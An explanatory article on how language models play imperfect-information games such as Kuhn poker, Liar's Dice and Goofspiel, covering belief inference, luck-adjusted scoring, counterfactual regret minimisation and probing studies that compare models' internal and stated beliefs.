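# Hidden Information, Bidding and Scouting in Games Played by Language Models

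## What do these games hide, and what must a player infer?

A game has imperfect information when a player must act without knowing some relevant fact, such as the opponent's card, how much money the opponent has left or a move the opponent has already made. Poker is a familiar example. Chess is not, because both players see the whole board. John von Neumann arrived at one of the central ideas in the theory of these games while studying poker, and in 1950 Harold Kuhn published a three-card version of poker small enough to solve by hand. By the end of the 2010s, specialised programs had beaten top professionals at full-sized poker.

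Language models are newer to these games. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it can play a game that nobody programmed it to play. It reads the rules, its own card and the betting so far, and writes back a move. These games appeal to researchers partly because the chips won or lost determine the result. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Game Arena*, a report on a competition platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, that models are close to the maximum score on fixed question sets, which may also have leaked into training data, whereas a game gets harder as the opponents improve.

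### Situations a player cannot tell apart

*OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a game library used in several of these experiments, classifies games by how many histories match each state. A history is everything that has happened so far, including the deal. In a perfect-information game, each state matches exactly one history, while in an imperfect-information game, some states match several. Backgammon is a perfect-information game even though its dice are random, because everyone sees the rolls. Card games usually involve both chance and hidden information.

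An information set is the collection of histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. If you hold the Queen in a three-card deck, your set contains one history in which the opponent has the Jack and one in which the opponent has the King. Your choice applies to both, so you cannot bet against the Jack and check against the King. The legal moves must also be the same in every history in the set, or you could use them to tell the histories apart.

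A belief assigns a probability to each possible value of what the player cannot see. Before any betting, a player holding the Queen should assign probability one half to each of the two cards the opponent could have.

### Cards, bids, purses and positions

The simplest form of hidden information is a private card. In Kuhn poker, two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. The third card stays face down. The first player checks (passes) or bets one more chip. If the first player checks, the second may also check or may bet. A player who faces a bet either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. *Pgx* (2023), a paper on fast game simulators, lists every way a hand can end. A player who folds loses one chip. If both players check, the one with the higher card wins one chip, and if a bet is called, that player wins two.

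Liar's Dice replaces the card with dice that each player rolls in secret. Players take turns making higher and higher claims about all the dice together, such as "at least two 3s", until someone challenges. Everyone then shows their dice, and the challenger loses if the claim is true; otherwise the claimant loses. Common versions use five dice each and often treat 1s as wild, but researchers tend to use one die per player. Suppose the dice have four sides and yours shows a 3. "One 3" is true, and "two 3s" is true with probability 1/4 before the opponent has said anything. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses this four-sided form and notes that it rewards inflated claims. A false claim carries no penalty if the opponent raises it instead of challenging.

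In Goofspiel, the hidden information is the opponent's current bid. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to n, and prize cards with the same numbers come up one at a time. Both players choose a card in secret and reveal them together. The higher card takes the prize, a tie discards it, and both bids leave the game. The player with the larger prize total wins. A fixed plan fares badly once the opponent guesses it. If each player has thirteen cards and one always bids the number on the prize, the other can bid one higher on prizes 1 to 12, play the 1 on the 13, and win by 78 points to 13.

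In a limited-information version, players learn who won each round but not which card the opponent bid, so they must also infer the opponent's remaining hand. If each player starts with the cards 1, 2 and 3, a player who bids the 2 in the first round and loses knows that the opponent bid the 3, while a player who bids the 3 and wins knows only that the opponent bid the 1 or the 2.

Dividing forces among several places is like making a sealed bid on each. *Skill Issue* (2026), which tests whether models keep their skills when the language of the prompt changes, includes a Colonel Blotto game in which each commander divides 20 units among three fields. Whoever takes most of the fields wins the round. There are 231 possible divisions if a field may stay empty. In auction games with private budgets, players don't know how much money their opponents have, so a low bid may come from a poor opponent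 or from a rich one who is saving.

The remaining games hide positions on a map. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. A player discovers a mark by trying to play on its square. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains agents on this game and forbids them from retrying a square they already know the opponent holds. Battleship, Stratego and Dark Chess also belong to this group. When the unseen pieces can move, as in Stratego, knowledge of a piece's position becomes outdated, unlike knowledge of a card in the opponent's hand.

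These games differ enormously in size. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) counted each game's information sets by walking through its complete game tree.

| Game (two players) | What a player cannot see | What gives it away | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | one card | checks and bets | 12 |
| Liar's Dice, one four-sided die each | one die | rising claims | 1,024 |
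| Goofspiel, five cards | the bid in this round | earlier bids | 347,810 |
| Goofspiel, five cards, limited information | this bid and past ones | who won each round | 236,450 |
| Colonel Blotto, one round | the allocation | nothing before the choice | 2 |
| Battleship on a 3×2 board | where the ships lie | hits and misses | 160,491 |

In Kuhn poker, each player can face two betting situations with each of three cards, which makes six information sets per player. Four-sided Liar's Dice has eight possible claims, which allow 256 rising sequences of claims (counting the empty one). Multiplying by the four faces a player may have rolled gives 1,024 information sets. In Goofspiel, the version that tells players less has fewer information sets because each set groups more histories together. A game with few information sets can still be hard. In Blotto, each player makes only one decision, but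 has no information on which to base it.

At the far end, *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) studies games where, at some decisions, more than 10^18 states are consistent with what both players know, which is too many for any human or machine to list one by one.

### What a bet says about a card

You hold the Queen in Kuhn poker. You check, and the opponent bets. Suppose you know that this opponent bets every King and one Jack in three. Out of six such deals the opponent has three Kings and three Jacks, and bets with all three Kings and one of the Jacks. One bet in four therefore comes from a Jack. Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how likely it was to produce the evidence, gives the same answer:

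P(Jack | bet) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4

The King has the remaining 3/4 probability. This updated belief is called the posterior. You would have learned more from a check than from the bet, because this opponent bets every King and so can check only with the Jack.

Nothing in the cards produced the 1/4. It came from an assumption about how the opponent plays. If the opponent bets every Jack as well, the bet carries no information and the posterior stays at one half. If the opponent never bets a Jack, the posterior for the Jack drops to zero. The right reply moves with it. Calling wins two chips against a Jack and loses two against a King, while folding always loses one. Against the opponent who bets everything, a call breaks even on average and so beats a fold. Against the opponent who never bluffs, a call loses two chips and you should fold. Each of these is a best response,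 the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent or belief. (At one Jack in three, calling and folding both lose exactly one chip on average, which is why that rate is the right one for the bettor.)

Theory is one source for a player's assumption about the opponent. A strategy names an action for every information set, and a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, such as betting with a Jack one time in three. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving language models' play, includes a Liar's Dice prompt with a computed example: challenge with probability 0.18, raise to three 2s with probability 0.37, and raise to three 3s with probability 0.45. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every equilibrium in Kuhn poker involves randomness, and under equilibrium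 play the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to the second.

Kuhn poker is also a zero-sum game, in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. With two players, this guarantees that a first player who follows an equilibrium strategy loses no more than 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against any opponent. The guarantee does not extend to three players. In known equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, one player can shift winnings between the other two without leaving equilibrium. Even with two players, equilibrium play may not win the most from a weak opponent. To do that, a player must play the best response to the opponent's strategy, which requires an accurate picture of the opponent's habits.

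The other source is the record of past hands, which can be short. In the Kuhn poker prompt from *EpiAgent* (2026), a training method built around beliefs about the opponent, the model must infer which of several player types it faces over a match of five hands. The opponent holds the Jack fewer than two times on average in five hands, which is hardly enough to estimate how often that opponent bluffs. The player with the most chips at the end wins the match, so a player who is behind on the last hand may do well to take a gamble that the average payoff per hand would not justify.

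### One result, three tasks

A win rate combines into one number how well a player does three things. The player must infer the hidden state, as in the calculation above. Where the rules allow scouting, the player must decide whether to give something up to learn more before acting. The player must also choose what to reveal, because the opponent is drawing inferences too.

Players can easily overlook what the opponent knows about their hand. Someone who bets only with the King reveals the card by betting, so the opponent knows to fold. Kubíček and Lisý describe a subtler version of the mistake. A poker player with two Kings who works out the opponent's play using only the histories consistent with that hand has in effect assumed that the opponent can see the Kings. The player must consider every hand that the opponent thinks is possible, including those the player knows they don't hold.

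A player can fail to infer the hidden card or fail to act on a correct inference, and the score can be the same. Against the opponent who never bets a Jack, one player with the Queen believes that a bet comes from a Jack, calls, and loses two chips. Another correctly believes that it comes from a King, but calls anyway and loses the same two chips. The chip count doesn't show whether a player needs to infer better or to act on what it has already inferred. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the models' written reasoning as well as their results. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) treats forming a belief from observations and acting on that belief as separate steps, either of which can fail.

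### How a language model takes a seat

A program called a harness connects the model to the game engine, which keeps the true state of the game. The harness sends the model a text description of what its player is allowed to see, extracts a move from the reply and passes that move to the engine. The engine checks that the move is legal and updates the state.

*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) includes a typical Kuhn poker prompt. It gives the private card (a Jack), the betting so far (one check), the size of the pot and two numbered actions, 0 for check and 1 for bet. The model must write its reasoning before its action, so that the explanation does not come after the fact. The prompt also contains two conflicting instructions, one to reply only with a digit and one to reply only in a structured format. Small defects like this are common enough that any account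 of why a model played badly should consider them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the prompt for a larger Kuhn poker, with three players and twenty cards, instead requires a single line containing only the action.

Many harnesses list the legal actions, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues leave the list out, so the model must work out from the betting what it may do. Their poker harness allows one retry after an illegal action. A second illegal action in a row becomes a check, or a fold if there is a bet to answer. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game with hidden hands, a random legal move immediately replaces any illegal one. The way illegal moves were handled hardly mattered there, because Gemma-4-31B named one only 21 times in 135,319 decisions and Qwen3-30B never did.

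Legal play is a low bar, though. The strongest tempo move in that game is to pass a debt of turns on to the opponent with two more added. The prompt stated the rule word for word. Agents trained on the game made the move with 31.9% of their attack cards, Gemma with 3.7% and Qwen with 0.6%. (The comparison is loose, since a player has to owe turns before the move is available.)

When the referee rejects a move, the harness usually adds the move and the referee's message to the transcript before prompting the model again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) investigates whether this record can lead a model to repeat the move rather than avoid it. It cites a Chinese-chess benchmark in which rejected moves made up a third of all calls in the failed trials of one protocol.

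A model remembers earlier hands only if the harness includes them in the text it reads. Without that record, it can't recognize a habitual bluffer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues divide their matches into episodes of 100 hands and supply the full history within each episode. They also show both players' cards after every hand, even when someone folded. This lets a model learn an opponent's habits much faster than in ordinary poker, where a successful bluff may never be revealed.

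Memory can also carry over between games. In *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed their finished games, stored the lessons in a bank, and read a selection of them before later games, with no change to the model itself. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the full method raised the average win rate over five games from 25.1% to 49.5%. In Kuhn poker the rate rose from 39.1% to 55.6%, but a rival method that only rewrote the prompt, without the bank, also reached 55.6%. In that game at least, better instructions were enough to produce the same gain, and the low score under the plain prompt had understated what the model could do. *MEMO* also found that small variations in a prompt could reverse the ranking of models.

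## How can play be scored when luck decides so much?

A good poker player can make the right decisions and still lose for thousands of hands. Most of the experiments with full-sized poker use Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five that everyone can see. Players measure their winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per hundred hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), but can easily win or lose ten or more on a single hand.

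Suppose the result of a hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, and the better player's true edge is 0.1 per hand. The average over n hands has a standard error of 10/√n, which is roughly how far it tends to fall from the true edge. For the edge to lie two standard errors from zero, the standard error must be 0.05:

n = (2 × 10 / 0.1)² = 40,000 hands

After 1,000 hands, the weaker player would still be ahead in about 38% of matches. After 40,000, the better player would almost always be ahead, but the lead would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. At the professional's edge of 0.05, it would take 160,000 hands to reach the same level of certainty. Evaluators put so much work into reducing the standard deviation because cutting it to a third divides the number of hands needed by nine, from 40,000 to about 4,400.

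Matches against humans have had the same problem. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands. Even after 80,000 hands, that huge margin was only on the edge of statistical significance. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports a winner among nine language models after just 3,799 hands. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error over that many hands is about 16 big blinds per hundred, three times a professional's edge.

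*Poker Arena* (2026) lists the results of seven models over 50 sessions, each starting with 1,000 chips. The GPT model won 565 chips in the first session and lost its whole stack in the second. The Claude model won 1,385 chips over the first thirteen sessions, 880 of them in one session. The paper reports bootstrap intervals, which measure the uncertainty in the results but don't reduce it. To compute them, a program draws sessions at random from the record, with repeats, and adds up the chips. It does this 10,000 times to show how much the total varies.

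### Playing each deal twice

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to play every deal twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped. Suppose model A holds the King in Kuhn poker and bets, and model B calls with the Queen, so A wins two chips. In the replay, B holds the King and bets, but A folds the Queen and loses one chip. A finishes the pair one chip ahead, entirely because the two models played the Queen differently. Some luck remains, because the same fold might have been a mistake if the opponent had held the Jack.

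Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffle the decks for a 100-hand episode in advance and play the episode twice. Each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 20,000 hands, so a tournament of ten models takes 900,000 hands. The models can see the earlier hands of an episode, so its hands are not independent. It is therefore safer to compute a standard error from the 100 mirrored pairs of episodes than from the 20,000 hands. Softmax, an AI company, extends the idea to six players by moving the players halfway around the table between the two playings.

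### Subtracting the luck

AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, goes further by estimating how lucky each hand was and subtracting the estimate. In a simplified version for Kuhn poker, the evaluator guesses before play that a King is worth one chip to its holder, a Queen nothing and a Jack minus one. A player who wins two chips with the King then scores 2 − 1 = 1, and one who loses a chip with the Jack scores −1 + 1 = 0. Each card is equally likely, so the adjustments average zero and leave the player's expected score unchanged. Poor guesses make the scores more scattered but still don't favour either player.

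In general, each correction is the expected value just before a random event minus the estimated value just after it. Burch and colleagues apply this to players' random choices as well as to the cards. If a program bluffs with a Jack one time in three, whether it bluffs this time is also luck, and an evaluator who knows the probability can correct for it. They also average over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely each one was given its actions. They can do this because the opponent can't see those cards and would have acted the same way against any of them.

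To use AIVAT, the evaluator must know the probabilities with which at least one player acts. A solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play, can supply its own, so AIVAT suits matches between a language model and a solver. In simulated no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues used AIVAT to cut the standard deviation from 26 chips per hand to 8 (a big blind was 2 chips), which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. Correcting for the cards alone lowered it only to 21. Only that smaller correction is available for matches between two language models, because nobody knows their probabilities.

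Adjusting for luck can turn a win into a loss. In 5,000 hands against Provost and colleagues' solver, GPT-5.4 won 29 big blinds per hundred hands in chips, but its luck-adjusted score was a loss of 17.8, with a standard error of 3.7. Claude Opus 4.6 went from a win of 20.9 to a loss of 20.4.

The method also saves money. *PokerSkill* (2026), a paper on improving language models' poker, puts the cost of a frontier model at $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands. It estimates that 5,000 adjusted hands are as precise as 150,000 raw ones, a thirtyfold reduction. Provost and colleagues give a tenfold reduction for the same service. The saving depends on how well the value estimates fit the players. In a small poker game, Burch and colleagues removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when the estimates came from the strategy both players used, and between 48% and 75% when one player called and raised at random.

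The evaluator must fix the estimates before seeing the results, because the corrections average zero only if the estimates don't depend on how the hands turned out. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, instead fitted the estimates to the hands being evaluated, 10,000 that the 2019 poker program Pluribus had played against professionals. For every player at the table, they could find one set of estimates that seemed to prove the player had won and another that seemed to prove the player had lost. The original analysis of Pluribus, which did not have this flaw, turned a raw loss of 70 ± 88 thousandths of a big blind per hand into a gain of 48 ± 25.

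### Ratings and ladders

When many models play one another, evaluators often summarise the results as skill ratings. TrueSkill, a rating system first built for matching players in online games, represents each player's skill as a bell curve. *TextArena* (2025), a collection of text games for language models, starts every model at a mean of 25 with a standard deviation of 25/3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that TrueSkill treats performance in a game as skill plus random noise, and updates both players' curves by Bayes' rule after each result. With the usual setting for the noise, when two newcomers play, the winner's mean rises from 25 to about 29.2 and the standard deviation falls from 8.3 to 7.2. Beating a much weaker player changes the rating far less.

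A rating can compare models even when their schedules are uneven, and it shows which models need more games. But it doesn't separate wins due to good cards from other wins, and it ignores the number of chips won. It also measures a model only relative to the others in the pool, and a single number for each player can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Fixed programs give a more stable scale. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) arranges existing game programs in levels. Level 0 plays random legal moves, and each higher level typically beats the one below in 70% to 90% of games. A language model moves up when it wins at least half its games against the current level. Where possible, a level includes several programs built by different methods, so that a model can't advance by exploiting the quirks of one. The scale is also easy to extend. Adding an eleventh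 model to a ten-model tournament requires ten new pairings, but here the new model plays only the programs, and its score remains comparable with those from earlier years.

The boundaries between levels are not firm. In hold'em, GPT-5.2 stayed at level 1 with a win rate of about 48%. The design assigns 64 games to each card-game match-up, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so another run could easily have promoted the model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached the top of the hold'em ladder, and *BotzoneBench* acknowledges a shortage of strong public poker programs to add above that level.

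### How a program computes an equilibrium

An equilibrium strategy can serve as an opponent of known strength and as a standard for individual decisions. The usual way to compute one starts from regret, which is the payoff another action would have earned minus the payoff the player got, with everyone else's choices held fixed. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the example of a player who bets a dollar on rock-paper-scissors, plays rock and loses to paper. The player's regret is 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors.

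Regret matching turns accumulated regrets into a mixed strategy. It counts negative totals as zero and gives each action a probability proportional to its total. Regrets of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced in 2007, applies this rule at every information set while a program plays both sides:

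1. The program starts with all actions equally likely everywhere.
2. At each information set, it computes the expected payoff of each action and of the current mix. The difference is the regret for that action.
3. It multiplies the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to this point if the player were trying to get there. Leaving out the player's own probabilities is what makes the regret "counterfactual", and it means the program also improves play in situations that the player currently avoids.
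4. It adds the result to a running total and uses regret matching to set the next strategy.
5. After many repetitions, it returns the average of all the strategies, weighted by how likely the player was to reach each information set.

In Kuhn poker, the second player may hold the Queen and face a bet. In the first round the opponent bets with half of all Jacks and half of all Kings, so calling breaks even on average and folding loses one chip. Calling and folding equally often loses half a chip on average, so the regret is +1/2 for calling and −1/2 for folding. The situation comes up with probability 1/6, so the regret totals become +1/12 and −1/12, and the next strategy always calls. Bluffing with a Jack then loses more chips, so the opponent bluffs less, and calling becomes a mistake. The strategies swing back and forth, but their average settles down. Neller and Lanctot warn that people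 often mistakenly expect the final strategy to be the equilibrium.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if each player's average regret is below some small number ε, the average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. CFR+, a later version of their method, resets negative regret totals to zero after each round and gives later strategies more weight. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the error of CFR+ in practice shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds, while the guaranteed limit on the original method's error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number.

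Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this ideal. It is the amount the strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, to an opponent who plays the best response to it. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 per game, because an opponent can always play paper. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) notes that some papers add the two players' exploitabilities and others average them, so published figures for the same strategies can differ by a factor of two.

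### Scoring the decision instead of the result

In the earlier example of a Queen facing a bet, if the opponent bets every King but only one Jack in ten, the bet comes from a Jack with probability 1/11. Calling then loses 18/11 of a chip on average, while folding loses one chip. A player who calls still wins two chips if the opponent happens to have the Jack, but an evaluator who scores the decision records a loss of 7/11 of a chip, the difference between calling and folding, whichever card turns up. This removes the luck of the deal from the score, so each decision provides evidence without thousands of repetitions. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) uses this approach in five small games, with eight measures of each decision, most of which rely on a CFR+ solution.

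A single decision still reveals little about how often a model bluffs. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A player may choose an action that loses value even against perfect play, or may choose reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors makes only the second kind of mistake, and breaks even on average against an opponent who picks all three moves at random. A match against a fixed equilibrium program therefore can't detect this mistake, and neither can a test that accepts any action the equilibrium sometimes uses. The blogger weyxie criticises this kind of test in *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*. To find wrong frequencies, an evaluator has to give the model the same decision many times or match it against an opponent that adapts.

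### Objections to an equilibrium yardstick

A game may have several equilibria. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with the Jack at any rate from zero to one in three, as long as they bet with the King three times as often. A model that bluffs at a different rate from the reference therefore looks wrong even though it loses no value. Kingston and colleagues treat distance from their reference as a deviation, not a loss of value. When they look for the best response to a belief, they accept every action that ties for the highest payoff. Exploitability avoids the problem in two-player zero-sum games because it is zero for every equilibrium strategy.

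A more serious complaint about scoring models against equilibrium play is that it gives no credit for exploiting a weak opponent. Extra folds against an opponent who never bluffs, for example, count against the model. Some of Kingston and colleagues' measures avoid this problem by comparing a model only with itself, for example before and after the game is reworded. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues score models by their winnings, and their prompt tells the model to start from equilibrium play and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. weyxie proposes three separate scores for the loss against equilibrium play, the loss against an opponent who plays the best response, and how well the model responds to a fixed strategy. This seems the best of these approaches, since a model could do well on any one of the three and badly on the others.

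For large games, nobody can compute the yardstick exactly. Two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes has nearly 10^18 states. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar cards together to get a simplified game of about 1.65 × 10^12 states. After two billion rounds, an opponent in that simplified game could exploit their strategy by only 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand. They could not compute the best response in the full game, so they also played their program against several strong existing ones. Researchers later brought exploitability in the full fixed-bet game below a thousandth of a big blind per hand, but no-limit hold'em is far larger. Evaluators of language models can likewise test against a range of opponents, accept a strong solver as an approximation, or use games small enough to solve. The solutions to small, famous games are probably in the training data, so some researchers generate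 new games.

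## Do language models track what the opponent holds, and act on it?

To tell whether a player held a wrong belief or failed to act on a right one, researchers need a record of what it believed before it moved. They can ask a language model what it believes, but the answer helps only if it matches whatever guides the model's moves. If the model's weights are public, they can also examine the numbers it computes while choosing a move. Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu do both in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. Kingston and colleagues rely on asking, which they do at about 1.2 million decisions.

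### Reading a belief from a model's internal states

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and transforms them layer by layer until the last layer yields a probability for each possible next word. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results to estimate something, such as the opponent's card. Researchers fit the weights on games where they know the answer, then test the probe on different games. Probing doesn't change the model, and the probe's output is not fed back into it.

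Sobotka and colleagues use Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (32 billion) and gpt-oss (20 billion). They take each model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its move. The prompts ask only for a move, so the models cannot reason in writing first.

The models play three kinds of game. In the repeated matrix games, both players choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model must estimate from a record of up to 30 rounds. In the twenty-card version of Kuhn poker, the model must infer the two other players' cards from up to three rounds of betting. The Chameleon is a four-player party game in which three players know which of 16 listed words is secret and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon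 is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word.

For comparison, the researchers ended the same text with a question, such as which card Player 0 most likely holds. They tested both methods on 800 matrix games, 400 poker hands and 230 rounds of The Chameleon. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. Some of the answers were barely better than always naming the most common value. The observation-belief gap, the paper's term for the distance between the truth and the belief a model forms about it, looks much wider in the models' answers than in their hidden states.

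The exception was the secret word, which the models named more accurately than the internal measure did. The candidate words change from round to round, so the researchers could not train an ordinary probe. They instead used a cruder measure, comparing the hidden state with the model's own numerical representation of each word. The exception is probably due more to this cruder measure than to the models.

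To test whether the model infers anything itself or only stores the record for the probe to analyse, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear formula directly on the payoffs and past moves, without a language model. This formula nearly matched the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which only takes counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or at telling which of two types of opponent the model faced. A linear formula can't work these out from the raw record, so the model must have done part of the computation.

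### Estimates that get worse as the game goes on

The models did poorly at inferences that required several steps. In one set of matrix games, the prompt described two possible opponent types and the model had to work out which one it faced. When the types differed only in how often they played A, the probes identified the right one more than 75% of the time in the larger models. When each type also had different habits in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. It stayed low or fell further when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, which left the model to work out how each type would play. A nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so using linear probes doesn't explain it.

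How easily a probe could learn to read the opponent's moves from Llama's hidden state also depended on when they were played. In round 15, it needed about 20 passes through the training data for the first and latest moves, but many more for those in the middle rounds. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, every round is equally informative, so a player should give each the same weight. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could exploit the pattern by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end. That would work only if the moves that are easiest to decode also have the most influence on the model's choice, which decoding alone cannot show.

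They also tested whether the models' beliefs change by the right amount after each new move. In one of their prompts, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and each B should multiply them by 0.37/0.72, or about 0.51. The researchers computed the correlation, over many games, between the logarithm of this factor and the logarithm of the factor by which the model's odds actually changed, so a perfect Bayesian would score 1.

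In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated ones. Then both got worse. The correlation for internal beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. A late A shifted its odds by less than the correct factor of 2.25, which makes a player slow to notice anything it did not learn at the start.

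### Does the model use what it has inferred?

Sobotka and colleagues measured the belief-action gap, the mismatch between a model's belief and its move, in 1,000 matrix games. For each game, they calculated the best response to the belief the probe decoded and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games for all three models. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent scores 100, Llama's own play scored 34.4. Acting on its decoded belief would have scored about 97.5, recovering 96.2% of the remaining distance.

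The headline figure of 95% counts every game in which the payoff would have risen at all, so a model that gives even a small probability to the worse action adds to the count. The average losses were large, though, at least for Llama. A bigger problem is that the payoffs were random. In about half of all such games, one action pays more whatever the opponent does, so the player doesn't need a belief about the opponent. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, B pays 5.4 points more than A if the opponent plays A and 3.5 more if the opponent plays B, so a model that chooses A has misread or ignored the payoff table. In the other games, the player needs to know only how often the opponent plays A, which the formula without a language model estimated nearly as well. The experiment is convincing evidence that these models choose badly when a count and a short calculation would be enough, but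 weaker evidence that they neglect a sophisticated belief.

Part of the explanation is a preference for the letter A. The model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but when B was the best response, its probability was much lower and varied widely. The model still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt made the choices more balanced and changed the models' play considerably, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

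The researchers also added the probe's weights to the model's hidden states to make it act as if the opponent had a different strategy or a higher card. They then checked whether its play shifted towards how it plays when the opponent really has that strategy or card. It did in about 70% of trials in matrix games, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the shift occurred no more often than chance. The decoded belief therefore has only a small influence on the move.

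Whether to call this a belief is partly a matter of definition. Sobotka and colleagues define "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate a linear formula can extract at the moment of choice, and they don't assume that the model uses it. They argue that the model could use it, because each later component also begins by applying a linear formula to the hidden state. But the researchers fitted the probe to thousands of games with the answers supplied, and nothing has shown the model which combination of its numbers to use.

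One result suggests that a model can play well without forming the belief that the researchers were looking for. The opponent's type was hardest to decode when the two types differed only in their payoffs, yet in that case Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. Both did better than when the prompt spelled out each type's strategy. They may have chosen their moves directly from the record and the payoffs, without working out which type they faced.

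### How far stated beliefs are from the right ones

Kingston and colleagues test three smaller models with 12 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo. The models play Kuhn poker, Leduc poker (six cards, two betting rounds and one face-up shared card), Goofspiel with four cards, Liar's Dice with one die each, and Dark Hex on a 2×2 board. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of the board without seeing each other's stones. For this game, the researchers also score how well the models use moves that reveal information. At each decision, the model chooses a move in response to one prompt and estimates the probability of each possible hidden state in response to another. The second prompt includes the same game state but not the move the model has just chosen.

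The standard is the equilibrium posterior, the belief that follows from Bayes' rule if the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. Kingston and colleagues measure the distance from it as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Suppose you hold the Queen in Kuhn poker, you check, and an equilibrium opponent bets. As before, the right belief is 1/4 for the Jack and 3/4 for the King. If a model answers 1/2 for each, its distance from the right belief is ½ × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/4, because a quarter of the total probability would have to move from the Jack to the King. The distance is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that have no possibility in common. The more familiar Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite when one belief rules out something the other allows, so a single bad answer could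 make an average infinite.

The table gives the averages for play without memory of earlier hands and at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely output.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | OLMo-2-13B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from the equilibrium posterior, all decisions** | | | |
| Stated belief | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Equal probability for every possibility | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
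| Correct first belief, never updated | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| **Same, after the first decision of a hand** | | | |
| Stated belief | 0.420 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| Correct first belief, never updated | 0.491 | 0.419 | 0.417 |
| **Probability on best responses to the stated belief** | | | |
| Model | 0.528 | 0.390 | 0.431 |
| Random action | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.375 |

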